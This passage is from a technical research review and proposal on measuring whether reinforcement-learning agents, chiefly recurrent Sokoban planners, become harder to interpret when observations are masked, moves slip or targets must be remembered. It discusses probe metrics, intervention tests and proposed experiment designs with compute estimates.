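Value smearing would be harmless if the old frames made no difference to what the agent does. To find out, the researchers recorded episodes, added noise to one frame, and fed the altered episodes back through the network. Every later frame stayed as it was. They then looked at the relative value of each action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (average of Q over all actions)

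Subtracting the average matters, because a change that raises every action's value equally has no effect on the agent's choice.

A single noisy frame could change which action had the highest value. In CartPole, this still happened 50 and 100 steps after the frame. Wang and colleagues call the effect recurrent-state contamination because the disturbance persists in the activations that the network carries forward.

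The noise might have worked by confusing the convolutional layers that process the image, in which case its effect would be weak evidence about memory. As a control, the team shuffled the first few frames of each episode without adding noise, so every image was one the network could normally encounter and only the order was wrong. The agents' later estimates and choices still changed. This happened with the LRU in BattleShip and MineSweeper and with a transformer in CartPole, so a model without a recurrent state can also be vulnerable.

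Results from the visible games are easier to judge. If the current frame is genuine and shows everything, a strange frame long ago should not affect the choice of action. In a hidden game, one surprising observation might be a good reason to change course. The researchers report similar effects in hidden games but say the errors are difficult to isolate.

An agent with memory may therefore not have a clean mechanism even when it can see everything. It no longer needs to remember, but training doesn't necessarily remove the influence of the past. Bush and colleagues saw a small example of this in Sokoban, when they opened a shorter route and the agent sometimes kept to its old plan. Some of the activity in the Sokoban network's unlabelled channels may also be left over from earlier steps, although nobody has checked.

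This also affects how to interpret an agent trained on a masked board. If its recurrent state turned out to be full of irrelevant detail, the hidden squares would not necessarily be the cause, because the same network might have stored just as much with the whole board visible. Only a comparison with an agent that has the same memory but sees the whole board can show whether masking made the difference.

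### Does gradient size measure use?

The recall density measures how sensitive an estimate is to small changes in old frames, which is not quite the same as how much the network uses those frames.

A network can depend completely on an old fact even when its gradient with respect to that fact is almost zero. For example, the self-refreshing memory c ← 0.9c + 0.2 tanh(c) preserves the sign of its starting value. If it starts at 1, a tiny change to that value shrinks to about 3% of its original size after 50 updates, but changing the value to −1 reverses the sign of what is stored. A well-protected memory could therefore have a low recall density.

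The density can also exaggerate the importance of old frames. Suppose an episode has 100 frames, and the gradient has size 1 for the latest frame and 0.01 for each of the others. The old frames together account for about half of the density, though none of them matters much individually. Their effects might even cancel out, since the measure ignores whether a change raises or lowers the estimate. Because the shares always add up to 1, they also don't show whether the gradients are large or small overall.

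For action values, part of the gradient may reflect changes that shift the values of all actions equally and so never influence behaviour. Wang and colleagues also define a version based on the agent's action probabilities, which avoids this problem.

The noise and shuffling tests are stronger evidence, because they are interventions and they change the agent's preferred action. But they give the network histories that would not occur in normal play, so a large effect may reflect how the agent fails more than how it usually works. Swapping in the recurrent state from a different ordinary episode that reached the same visible position would be a fairer test. Neither the gradients nor these interventions show which channels carry the old information or what they represent.

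### More information about the same game

Tao and colleagues make a related comparison to decide which tasks are suitable for testing memory. They call a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, when everything else is roughly equal. Without this difference, a better score from an agent with memory must have some other cause.

In several simulated robot tasks, Tao and colleagues compared a recurrent agent that saw only part of the robot's state with an agent without memory that saw all of it. The recurrent agent did better more often than not, although it had less information. The comparison changes both the observation and the network, and the choice of network seems to have mattered more. The number of game copies run in parallel during training also had a large effect on scores, even with the total number of steps held constant.

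The final benchmark uses tasks that pass the test. Over 30 training runs, three learning methods with memory all beat an agent that relied on the current observation but fell short of the reference with more information. In Battleship, however, that reference is the average score of a hand-written strategy that uses the best possible beliefs about the ships, not the score of the same agent with a better view.

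The cleanest comparison may be in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials. Tao and colleagues hide the agent's inventory, so it has to remember what it is carrying, and compare it with a transformer trained with the inventory visible. Crafter hides much of its world in both versions, so hiding the inventory adds a memory demand to a game that is already partially observable. Comparing the two agents' activations could test whether a network stores its inventory in a readable form, but Tao and colleagues measured only returns.

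### Comparisons that add chance

Few comparisons vary chance, and fewer vary both chance and the agent's view. A small study by Ovalle and Lucas (2021), *Predictive Control Using Learned State Space Models via Rolling Horizon Evolution*, comes closest to a full design. A rat starts in one corner of a 7 × 7 grid and has to reach cheese in the opposite corner without falling into a hole. In the game's four versions, the agent sees either the whole grid or the 3 × 3 area around it, with or without a spider that moves at random and ends the episode if it meets the rat.

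| | Whole grid visible | 3 × 3 view |
|---|---|---|
| No spider | Learns the task, using more steps at first | Learns the task, using fewer steps at first |
| Random spider | Slower at first, more reliable later | Quicker at first, less reliable later |

The effect of restricting the agent's view depended on whether the grid contained something unpredictable. Without the spider, the restricted view did no lasting harm. The start, cheese and hole never moved, so the agent could presumably learn one route and had little to remember. With the spider, the agent that saw the whole grid initially stayed near its starting corner, apparently to avoid an encounter, but later learned to get past the spider more reliably. The agent with the small view rarely saw the spider and took more risks.

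Ovalle and Lucas measured success and the number of steps over three training runs. They also looked at pictures of the grid generated by the agent's learned model, and found that the agent could solve the task well before those pictures were accurate. They did not analyse how the model represents the spider. The agent did not learn to plan either, since a fixed procedure tried out action sequences in the model and chose the best. A moving enemy introduces a different kind of randomness from a slippery floor. The smaller view also came with a smaller image and some changes to the network.

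POPGym Arcade contains another near-pair: CartPole and NoisyPole, which adds random disturbances to the cart and the pole. In the visible versions at the hardest level, the network without memory scored 0.95 in CartPole and 0.70 in NoisyPole, while Wang and colleagues' LRU, which has memory, scored 0.97 in both. The difficulty levels may not match exactly between the two games, but memory was clearly useful in NoisyPole even though nothing was officially hidden. Perhaps the LRU averages several frames because a single image can't show speeds precisely enough. If so, the visible version of NoisyPole is not quite fully observable in practice.

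Random transitions can also make old observations less useful. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compares two ways of training agents in partly hidden tasks and analyses the effect of letting them look back over more steps. A longer window lets an agent get closer to the behaviour of one that sees everything when transitions are deterministic, but it may not when they are random. In the extreme case, the environment jumps to a completely random state at every step, so past observations give the agent no information about the current state. A Sokoban floor that slips once in twenty moves is far from that extreme.

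*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) offers finer control through small artificial environments. An experimenter can separately adjust the probability of a random transition, the delay before a reward and the length n of the state sequence that earns it, while the other settings stay at their defaults. A training run can take about 35 seconds on one laptop core, so varying one setting many times takes little compute.

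Increasing the reward delay d adds a memory demand less directly than increasing the sequence length n. Rajan and colleagues write that an agent needs its last n + d observations and actions to compute the best policy when rewards arrive d steps late. But a reward the agent has already earned usually arrives whatever it does next, so remembering that reward shouldn't change the best action unless the episode might end first. With a larger n, the agent has to know how much of a longer sequence it has completed. This comparison is an inference from the definitions. The published experiments measure reward, and the basic environments have abstract states, with no map on which to draw a plan.

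### The missing comparison of circuits

Nobody seems to have trained the same planner with and without hidden squares or random slips and then compared the circuits. The same is probably true of longer memory demands, though this is less certain. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. analysed Sokoban agents only in the ordinary game. The controlled comparisons measure returns, gradients and responses to altered inputs. For agents built on language models, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) similarly describes existing work on mechanisms as limited to toy environments or static settings.

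Some studies appear to test agents only in a partially observable game, without a fully visible version for comparison. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) examines the activity of GRU agents that explore mazes through a 3 × 3 window, and *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) probes a transformer trained on poker for beliefs about the strength of a hand.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer, with a fully visible grid world and a version covered by fog. The researchers "initially planned" to repeat all their tests in the fog, which suggests that they did not finish the fog tests. Squares in the fog version also stay uncovered once the agent has seen them, so it would test hidden information with little memory demand.

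It would be useful to separate the effects of hiding information from those of forgetting it, because hiding can lower performance even when nothing is forgotten. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) asks multimodal language models to identify handwritten digits, shown either whole or through a series of glimpses. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview identified 99.0% of the whole digits but only 38.0% from glimpses, although it could look back at all of them. It may have chosen poor glimpses or failed to combine them, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which. The models were not trained separately on the two versions.

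*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) is the nearest comparison of what networks learn internally. It trains GRU agents on hidden automata, small machines whose state the agent has to infer, and uses probes to measure how much of that state the agents' activations contain. In one difficult task, letting the agent keep the machine in its current state nearly doubled the reward and roughly doubled the amount of state a probe could recover. A change to the environment can therefore make an agent's representation much more readable. But this change affects what the agent can do rather than what it can see, and the agent also performs far better with it, so the result can't show whether hidden information makes equally capable agents harder to explain.

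## How can one measure whether an agent has become harder to explain?

Suppose one agent learns Sokoban with the whole board visible and another learns it with most squares hidden, and a probe for planned moves scores much lower on the second agent. The second agent may have a more complicated mechanism, but that is only one of three possible reasons for the lower score.

- **The mechanism is more complex.** The second agent may combine a map of squares it has seen with a route planner. Any full description of it would then be longer, whatever tools produced the description.
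- **The tools fit it less well.** The second agent may have an equally simple plan but store it somewhere the probe doesn't look. In the ordinary Sokoban network, most channels are shifted a square or two relative to the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found each channel's shift by trying 25 of them and keeping the best fit. Without this correction, the same channels would have looked much noisier.
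- **The agent is less competent.** It may make poor plans and keep abandoning them, so that its activations predict its later moves badly.

All three can lower nearly every score that researchers use.

### Probe scores

The simplest measure is a probe's score on the agent's activations minus the score of an identical probe on the bare observation. Bush and colleagues score each answer ("left", "never" and so on) by F1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the squares where that answer is correct and is usually right when it gives that answer. They average the F1 scores over the five answers. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the agent never steps onto roughly four fifths of the squares again, so a probe that always answered "never" would score well.

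The result depends on the size of the probe. For the agent's own steps, a probe that reads one square of the last layer scores 0.85, while a probe on the observation scores 0.23. With a 3 × 3 window, the scores are 0.90 and 0.46. The margin shrinks from about 0.6 to a little over 0.4, although the agent and the concept are the same.

Hiding squares also changes the baseline, because a probe trained on a masked observation has less information and should do worse. The margin over the baseline could then grow even if the agent's activations were no easier to read. It would be safer to give the baseline probe the full board in both games and report the raw scores as well.

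A good probe score may also reflect what the probe has memorised. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by training a second probe on random labels. In the paper's main example, the real task is to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. The control task gives each word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

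| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large one can memorise so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

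In a board game such as Sokoban, a probe could memorise how often boxes leave each square. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where the outcome its probes predict is more common early in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among items at the same position in the chain. The equivalent in Sokoban would be to shuffle each square's labels between levels. A control probe trained on these labels could learn what usually happens on a square, but not what the agent plans to do there in a particular level.

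Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that reached 74.48% on a control task. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe's capacity determines its control score. Activations can also make memorising easier, and an agent that keeps a detailed record of its past might have activations of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell what the probe has used.

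Minimum-description-length probing measures how easily a probe can extract a concept, as well as how accurately. It counts the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender trains a probe on the first batch of labels, uses its predictions to compress the next batch, then retrains on both. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a blind guess among five answers takes 2.32 bits. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and each takes 2.32 bits until the probe is trained and 0.5 bits afterwards. If the probe needs 100 labels to reach that level, the total is about 682 bits. If it needs 500, the total is about 1,411 bits, although the final accuracy is the same. On a slippery floor, random slips would add to the total even if the agent's plan were perfectly clear from its activations.

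### When the tool changes and the agent does not

Intervention success, the share of trials in which an edit to the network produces the intended behaviour, also depends heavily on the tool. For example, researchers edited the Sokoban network in 2024 using directions found by probes, while in 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues edited its path channels directly. The 2025 study tested 10,000 moves and counted a success if the researchers could make the agent take any alternative action.

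| What the experimenters edited | Success for box moves | Success for the agent's own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Directions found by a probe | 82.5% | 20.7% |
| Movement channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |

The plan for the boxes looks four times as easy to control as the plan for the agent's own steps when the edits use the probe, but only 1.6 times as easy when they use the channels. The network was the same in both cases, so a score of 20.7% was a poor guide to how hard its mechanism was to explain. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two kinds of edit may have differed in strength. For box moves, the gain from using the channels instead of the probe is about the size of the margins of error.

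Even 53.2% probably understates how well the channels work, because the team included moves where the agent was pushing a box, when these channels don't affect its next action. If the agent was pushing in 40% of the trials and the edit never worked in those, the edit's success rate in the other trials would be 0.532 ÷ 0.6, or 89%.

A high score can be equally misleading. Edits to the channels that hold the next action succeeded 98.9% to 99.7% of the time, but these channels are close to the network's output. Controlling them shows how the network carries out a decision but reveals very little about how the network reached that decision.

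The results also depend on the strength and location of the edit. Bush and colleagues found that edits failed more often when they were too weak or too strong. Their main agent responded to probe vectors at normal size, but an agent with nine layers and one tick per move needed vectors four times as large. At a single fixed strength, the nine-layer agent would have seemed harder to explain. In the nine-layer agent, a probe decoded box routes slightly better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits to those routes worked much better at layer 6. An experimenter who picked the layer with the best probe score would have underestimated how well the agent could be steered.

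### Ablations and labels

If a proposed circuit explains an agent, it should preserve most of the agent's performance on its own. An experimenter can test this by replacing all activations outside the circuit with zeros, averages or values from other episodes, and measuring how much performance remains. The Sokoban experiment was a weaker test because it erased only what the non-path channels had stored, so the small loss of performance doesn't show that the path channels are sufficient.

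A good circuit can score badly if the rest of the network is replaced with zeros, because the network may then behave in ways it never would in normal play. A circuit can also score well just by being large, so its size should be reported with its score. If a search algorithm chose the circuit, as in DreamerV3, the report should also include the results of the same search on an untrained network.

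Counting unlabelled units is easier. In the Sokoban network, 21 of 96 channels (22%) have no label. But this count doesn't reflect how important each channel is or how good its label is. Taufeeque and colleagues report in their notes that removing one channel, which marks targets and boxes, changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels. Another channel counts as a labelled path channel although they describe it as "unclear". An analyst could lower the unlabelled share by accepting vaguer labels.

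### Proofs and predictions

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a stricter test, in which the analyst uses an explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number. Without an explanation, one can prove this only by running the network on every possible input. With a good explanation, the proof requires far less computation and still guarantees an accuracy close to the real one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it scores an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

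So far, the 2024 paper has tried this on transformers with a single attention layer that pick the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was the small errors the explanation doesn't account for, because a proof has to assume the worst case for each one, and these add up. The Sokoban network is much larger, and much of the activity is unexplained even in its labelled channels.

Proof length would also be a poor way to compare a dry floor with a slippery one, because the slippery floor would make the proof longer even if the network were unchanged. On a dry floor, running an agent once on a level proves that it solves that level, provided it always takes its most probable action. On a slippery floor where any move can go in any of four directions, there are more than a million possible sequences for the first ten moves. A recurrent network may react differently to each of them, even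 when they lead to the same board.

An analyst can also use an explanation to predict what the agent will do on new levels. This is close to what most people mean by understanding, but behaviour is often predictable without knowing the mechanism. In the Procgen maze, Mini and colleagues used three distances, and nothing from inside the network, to avoid more than a third of the errors they would have made by always guessing "cheese". In Sokoban, predicting that the agent will solve the level is correct for 99.3% of the easiest levels.

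The useful test levels are those where an analyst who knows the agent's mechanism would make different predictions from one who has only watched the agent. An analyst using the known Sokoban mechanism would predict poorly on some of these levels, because it doesn't explain when the agent switches boxes. In a game where the agent can slip at random, the analyst should predict the agent's choice on each board that comes up, because nobody can predict the slips.

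### Matching performance and repeating the training

Bush and colleagues measured how probe scores change during training by saving the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million and training new probes each time. Most of the rise came early, but the scores at 50 million steps were still somewhat below those of the finished agent, which had trained for 250 million. A less competent agent can therefore look harder to explain even in the same fully visible game.

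Hiding squares lowers the best result any agent could achieve, so comparing agents that solve the same share of levels isn't quite enough. A masked agent that solves 80% of levels may be playing almost perfectly, whereas an agent with a full view that solves 80% is only partly trained. A second comparison could use agents that are equally close to the best known result for their own game. If the two comparisons disagree, competence is probably affecting the measure.

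Some measures use only the weights, so a change in behaviour can't affect them directly. To follow the competition between routes during training, Taufeeque and colleagues calculated

(self − cross) ÷ (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average weight to channels for other directions. A value of +1 means that each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others. The network reached +1 after 19 million of its 2 billion training steps. However, the formula ignores the size of the weights. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 give the same result as 0.5 and −0.2, roughly the values at the end of training.

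Retraining the same network from different starting weights also changes the results. Five networks trained on ordinary Sokoban had between 28 and 38 planning channels, so finding 28 in a single masked agent would not show that masking had any effect. With five agents per game and a similar spread, the averages would have to differ by about six channels for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Concepts that suit the visible game

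Researchers chose the usual Sokoban concepts to suit a game where everything is visible and every push works. Even there, the scores of Bush and colleagues' one-square probes fell moderately after a small change to the concept, when they probed for the direction in which the agent leaves a square instead of the direction from which it arrives. In Mini PacMan, the original concept barely worked.

An agent that can't see the whole board may plan to look down a corridor and then push whichever box it finds there. A single arrow on a square can't express this plan, so the usual probes would score badly even if the network represented the plan in a simple way.

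The same bias affects labels and circuits. Taufeeque and colleagues checked their labels for channels that mark targets, boxes or the agent by predicting the channels' activity from the current image alone, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual activity. On a masked board, such a channel might keep marking a target that has turned grey, though the image would no longer show it. The correlation would then fall even though the channel still marked targets.

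The team also left the forget gate out of most of its analysis, because replacing its values with averages at the start of each move reduced performance by only 2.7%. On a masked board, the network might need that gate to remember walls. A circuit without it would fail, and the agent would seem harder to explain only because the circuit came from another game. To limit this bias, researchers could spend equal effort looking for concepts in each game and then test every concept on both agents.

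### Does it depend on the analyst?

Some would object that how easily we can explain an agent depends on how clever we are. Within about a year, researchers learned to read the Sokoban network's plan without probes, although its weights hadn't changed. An agent that seems very hard to explain today may become easy to explain with one good idea. The objection also applies to compact proofs, since a proof may be long only because nobody has found a shorter one.

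Failing to explain an agent doesn't show that it can't be explained, because a better analyst might succeed. A comparison between two agents is easier to defend. Before seeing any results, researchers can write down the probes, layers, edit strengths and thresholds they will use, and how many hours they will spend. They then apply the same procedure to both agents. If agents with masked observations score lower under this procedure, others can check that result, and it will still be true if someone later finds a better way to explain those agents.

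Taufeeque and colleagues' automatic labelling is close to such a procedure. For each channel, it computes the AUC, the probability that the channel is more active on a square where a given move will happen than on one where it won't. A channel gets a label if its AUC is above 0.95, and the team used the same rule for all five networks. But the method isn't neutral, because the team designed it after studying the ordinary game. On a slippery floor, noisy move labels alone would probably push some path channels below the threshold.

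A fixed procedure can therefore work better on one game than the other, even when it is applied identically to both agents. The best protection is to use several procedures with different weaknesses. If the masked agents are harder to explain under all of them, at matched performance and over several training runs, the most likely reason is that their mechanism is more complex. A difference that mostly disappears under a better procedure was probably caused by the original one.

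## Which experiments are missing, and how would they be run?

Comparing circuits across the three conditions requires training the Sokoban agent on the ordinary game and on versions where part of the board is hidden, where moves can fail, or where the agent must remember something. The network, levels and training method can stay the same, so the existing setups need few changes. The designs below are proposals, and the predicted results are inferences from the known mechanism.

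### A common starting point

All versions would use the DRC(3,3) network, the 900,000 Boxoban training levels and the budget of 250 million transitions (single steps of play) that Bush and colleagues used. The two published setups differ in three details that matter here.

- **The observation.** Bush and colleagues give the network seven numbers for each square, one for each thing the square can contain. An experimenter can add an eighth for "unknown". The control agent would also receive this number, always set to 0, so that both networks have the same number of weights. The network of Taufeeque and colleagues receives a small image in which walls are black. Blacking out hidden squares there would make them look like walls.
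- **The step penalty.** It is 0.01 points in the first setup and 0.1 in the second. Thirty extra steps of looking around would therefore cost 0.3 or 3 points, so the smaller penalty is better for a game where agents need to explore.
- **Waiting.** The first setup lets the agent stay where it is, and the second doesn't. An agent that can wait has no need to walk in circles to gain thinking time, so its early walks are better evidence that it is looking for something.

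Every version, including the control, should also train on longer sequences. Both teams use sequences of 20 steps, so the training signal can't directly connect a move with something the agent saw 25 steps earlier. Sequences of 60 steps would cover most levels, since the median solution in the training set takes 30.

Both teams also use a discount factor of 0.97, which is too low for caution to be worthwhile. A detour of two moves reduces the value of all later rewards by 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%. Suppose one move in ten slips, with the three wrong directions equally likely. An agent walking past a box then has a 3.3% chance of pushing it, so the detour isn't worthwhile even if every such push would lose the level. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour reduces the value of later rewards by only 2.0%, and an agent can gain by being careful. If researchers kept 0.97 and found a reckless agent,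 they could easily conclude that it was unable to weigh risks, when it was maximising its reward.

Because of these changes, the published agents can't serve as the control, so the experimenters would have to train new agents on the ordinary game with the new settings.

### Hiding distant squares

For occlusion, the simulator replaces every square more than a set distance from the agent with "unknown". The board's coordinates stay fixed. If the agent can see two squares in every direction, including diagonally, it sees between 9 and 25 of the 64 squares, depending on its position. The average is 18 squares (28%) if it spends equal time on every square. At a distance of four, the average rises to 42 squares (66%). At seven, nothing is hidden, so the same program can also produce the unmasked control.

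An agent that cannot see every square might form a belief about the hidden ones, keep a map of what it last saw, or rely on reactive habits. Each strategy should affect the path channels, the extension kernels and the pruning of dead ends differently.

| | Belief | Last-seen map | Reactive habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path channels | Routes enter unseen areas, more strongly where the way is probably clear | Routes use remembered squares and treat all unseen squares alike | Routes fade once their squares leave the window |
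| Extension kernels | As in the control, with extra input about which squares are probably open | As in the control | Weak, or useful only over short distances |
| Pruning | Can start at a wall the agent has never seen but has reason to expect | Starts at walls the agent has seen, even after they turn grey | Starts only at walls in view |

To identify reactive agents, the experimenter can build pairs of levels that differ in one square, a wall in one level and floor in the other. In both levels, the agent sees the square, walks away and reaches the same position, with the same squares in view. If the path channels around the hidden square still differ between the two levels, the network has stored information about that square.

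To test whether an agent has a belief about unseen squares or only a map of what it last saw, an experimenter needs to change the odds that a square contains a box without showing the agent that square. Suppose the agent has found three of the four boxes. In one level, only two unseen squares could contain the last box, so each has roughly a 50% chance. In another, twelve squares could contain it, at about 8% each. If the agent has a belief, its activity for "box" at a given unseen square should be higher in the first level, whereas an agent with only a last-seen map should have the same activity in both. The experimenter can then raise that activity and see whether the agent goes to look at the square.

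### Letting moves fail

Each move fails at random with probability p, which is 0.1 in the test version and 0 in the control. What happens after a failure matters more than the exact value of p. If the agent stays where it is, the best routes hardly change, so this version can only measure the effect of delay. The rival predictions can be told apart only if a failed move sends the agent in one of the other three directions.

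| | Plans as if moves succeed | Fixed safety margin | Weighs results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path channels | Same routes as in the control | Routes keep away from all boxes | Routes keep away from boxes that a slip would trap |
| Extension kernels | One landing square per move | One landing square, with weaker growth beside boxes | Perhaps some weight on squares where a slip would land |
| Pruning | Starts at obstacles | Also starts, weakly, beside any box | Also starts beside boxes that a slip would trap |

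Examining the kernels is unlikely to settle the question. If their weights matched the probabilities, each wrong direction would have about 4% of the weight of the right one (0.033 ÷ 0.9). Many kernels in the ordinary network already have an extra square or two, so a difference this small would be hard to detect.

Pruning offers a better test. The experimenter builds pairs of levels in which the agent can walk past a box or take a short detour. In one level of each pair, a slip would push the box into a dead end, and in the other it would push the box onto open floor. If the network accounts for where a slip would push the box, it should have more negative activity beside the box in the first level. If it keeps a fixed margin around boxes, it should have some in both levels, and if it doesn't account for slips at all, it should have none in either.

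Agents sample their moves during training, so even the control has a slip rate. The experimenters should record how often it takes a move other than the one it rates highest. For the tests, they can draw all the slips in advance, as in Ng and Jordan's construction, and give every agent the same list. Two agents' results on the same level would then differ because of their choices rather than luck.

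### Hiding the targets

In the memory experiment, the simulator shows the four targets for the first three steps and then displays them as ordinary floor. It must also display a box on a target as an ordinary box, because the standard observation distinguishes boxes on targets from other boxes.

Hiding the targets in Sokoban to add a memory demand also adds occlusion. This is unavoidable, because a player who can see everything relevant has nothing to remember. But the experimenter can vary how long the agent must remember the same four hidden facts. In the long-delay version, the targets never return. In the short-delay version, they reappear for one step in every five, so the agent never has to remember them for more than four steps. Levels, rules and thinking time are the same in both. A third version, in which the targets stay visible, serves as the control for measuring the combined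 effect of hiding and remembering.

The agent could remember where the targets are, or it could plan its routes while the targets are visible and remember only the routes.

| | Remembers the targets | Remembers the routes |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | Routes can fade and grow back | Complete routes appear early and must last |
| Extension kernels | Keep growing routes back from remembered targets | Do most of their work while the targets are visible |
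| Pruning | A blocked route gives way to another route to the same target | A blocked route disappears, and the agent no longer knows where the box should go |

To test whether the agent remembers the targets or only the routes, the experimenter can wait until the targets have vanished, then add a wall that blocks a planned route but leaves another way to the same target. Bush and colleagues found that their agent could make a new plan when a wall appeared in the ordinary game. With the targets gone, the agent should still be able to do this if it remembers them, but not if it remembers only the routes. As a second test, the experimenter can wipe the path channels once and hold the agent still. The routes should reappear only if the network has stored the targets outside those channels.

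The forget gate should also matter more here than in ordinary Sokoban, where replacing its values with averages barely reduced performance. If nothing refreshes a stored number, keeping half of it for four steps (12 updates) requires a gate value of about 0.944, and keeping half for 30 steps requires about 0.992. Taufeeque and colleagues start training with a constant of 1 added to the gate's input, which gives a value of about 0.73, so only 2% of a stored number survives four steps. If agents fail to learn the long-delay version, a larger starting constant in every version may help.

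### Testing an existing agent

Many of these experiments are worth trying on a trained agent before training a new one. Taufeeque and colleagues have released their networks and code, so one would only need to run the tests. These would show which parts of the existing mechanism fail under a new condition, but not what an agent would learn if it were trained under that condition from the start.

Slips are the easiest condition to test this way, because the board after a slip is still an ordinary Sokoban board. Hiding the targets is almost as easy. Under the known mechanism, once the targets look like floor, the observation no longer helps to stop routes there. If the target channels can't stop routes alone, routes should start to run past where the targets were.

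Masking is harder to interpret because the network has never seen an "unknown" square. Wang and colleagues' memory tests showed that one strange frame can disturb an agent's choices long afterwards, so an agent that fails on a masked board may be confused more by the grey squares than by the missing information. The experimenter can display the hidden squares as floor in one test and as walls in another, and trust only the results that appear in both. However, Bush and colleagues give examples of their agent forming plans on other unfamiliar boards, some with extra boxes and targets and some with the agent itself missing.

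A compromise is to continue training an already trained agent under the new condition. This takes less compute than training a new agent, but the agent may adapt its old mechanism instead of learning the one it would have learned from scratch.

### The full design and its cost

The experiment combines three conditions with two settings each: full or masked view, certain or slippery moves, and short or long delay. This gives eight combinations, or cells. The targets vanish in all eight, so the third condition changes only the length of the delay. Before they vanish, the simulator should show them even on masked squares, because otherwise the mask would also change how much the agent knows about the targets.

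The design has eight cells, so training five times per cell takes 40 runs, or 10 billion transitions at 250 million per run. Ordinary Sokoban isn't one of the cells because its targets never vanish, so comparing against it requires five more runs.

| Stage | Cells | Runs per cell | Transitions per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on existing agents | None | None | None | No training |
| Pilot | 5 | 3 | 100 million | 1.5 billion |
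| Full design | 8 | 5 | 250 million | 10 billion |
| Ordinary Sokoban | 1 | 5 | 250 million | 1.25 billion |

The full design is large but not unusual. Taufeeque and colleagues trained three architectures five times each, for about 2 billion steps per run and about 30 billion in total.

The pilot would include ordinary Sokoban, the mask alone, slips alone, and hidden targets with each delay. A run of 100 million transitions should be long enough for a first look. The DRC agent of Taufeeque and colleagues solved 95.4% of the easiest levels and 47.9% of medium ones at that point, compared with 97.9% and 66.6% at 500 million. Most of the benefit from extra thinking time had appeared by 70 million steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the competition between routes in place by 19 million. The new conditions may slow all of this down, and one purpose of the pilot is to find out whether they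 do. If masked agents barely learn to play, the experimenters can widen the window before running the full design.

Training time depends on the hardware. At 10,000 transitions per second, 10 billion would take about 12 days, and at 1,000 per second about four months. A short trial run of each version would give the actual speed. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote their Sokoban simulator in C++ on top of EnvPool, a library for running many games in parallel, and based their training code on Cleanba, an open-source package. A mask changes only what the simulator shows, and a slip changes only which move it executes, so the training code needs few changes.

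Rewriting the simulator to run on a graphics processor might help. The games that Wang and colleagues built this way run about 10,000 times as fast as Atari games on an ordinary processor. But the gain for Sokoban could be far smaller, because the DRC network computes nine layers for every move, which a faster simulator wouldn't speed up.

Crossing the conditions also uses the runs more efficiently than testing each condition separately, because every run contributes to all three comparisons. With five runs on each side, the average number of planning channels would have to differ by about six to make chance an unlikely explanation. The full design compares 20 masked runs with 20 unmasked ones, so a difference of about 2.5 channels is enough if the spread is similar. Showing that one condition changes the effect of another would require that effect to change by about five channels.

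### Other explanations and how to exclude them

Each condition also changes things that can make an agent look harder to explain without making its mechanism more complicated.

Slips will leave some levels unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues report that once their agent detects that a level is unsolvable, it walks in cycles until time runs out. Such episodes would fill the data with aimless movement, and probes would score badly on them. The remedy is to run a solver whenever a slip moves a box and cut the episode there if no solution remains. Taufeeque and colleagues' solver took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level, so this is practical for a few thousand test episodes but not during training. A list of corners and other squares from which a box can't reach a target would catch many cases much faster.

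All three conditions will probably lower the agents' returns. The experimenters should save each network regularly during training, so that they can match agents both by solve rate and by closeness to the best known result for their own version of the task. Both matches should use solved levels rather than reward, because reward also falls when an agent takes longer to solve a level.

Agents that explore or slip take more steps per level, so the same number of transitions covers fewer levels. At 30 steps per level, 250 million transitions make about 8.3 million episodes, or roughly nine visits to each training level. At 60 steps, both figures halve. Variety in training may affect how easy a network is to interpret, so experimenters should report results both after equal transitions and after equal episodes. They should also raise the time limit, about 120 steps in both published setups, to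 perhaps 200 in every version, because masked agents will otherwise run out of time on levels they could have solved.

A masked agent explores more, walking over extra squares, many only to look around. This changes what a probe for the agent's own steps has to predict. Probes for box pushes should be affected less, so their results deserve more weight. The experimenters can also make the control agent follow a masked agent's exploratory walk before it plays freely. Both agents will then have the same recent movements, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from what they saw.

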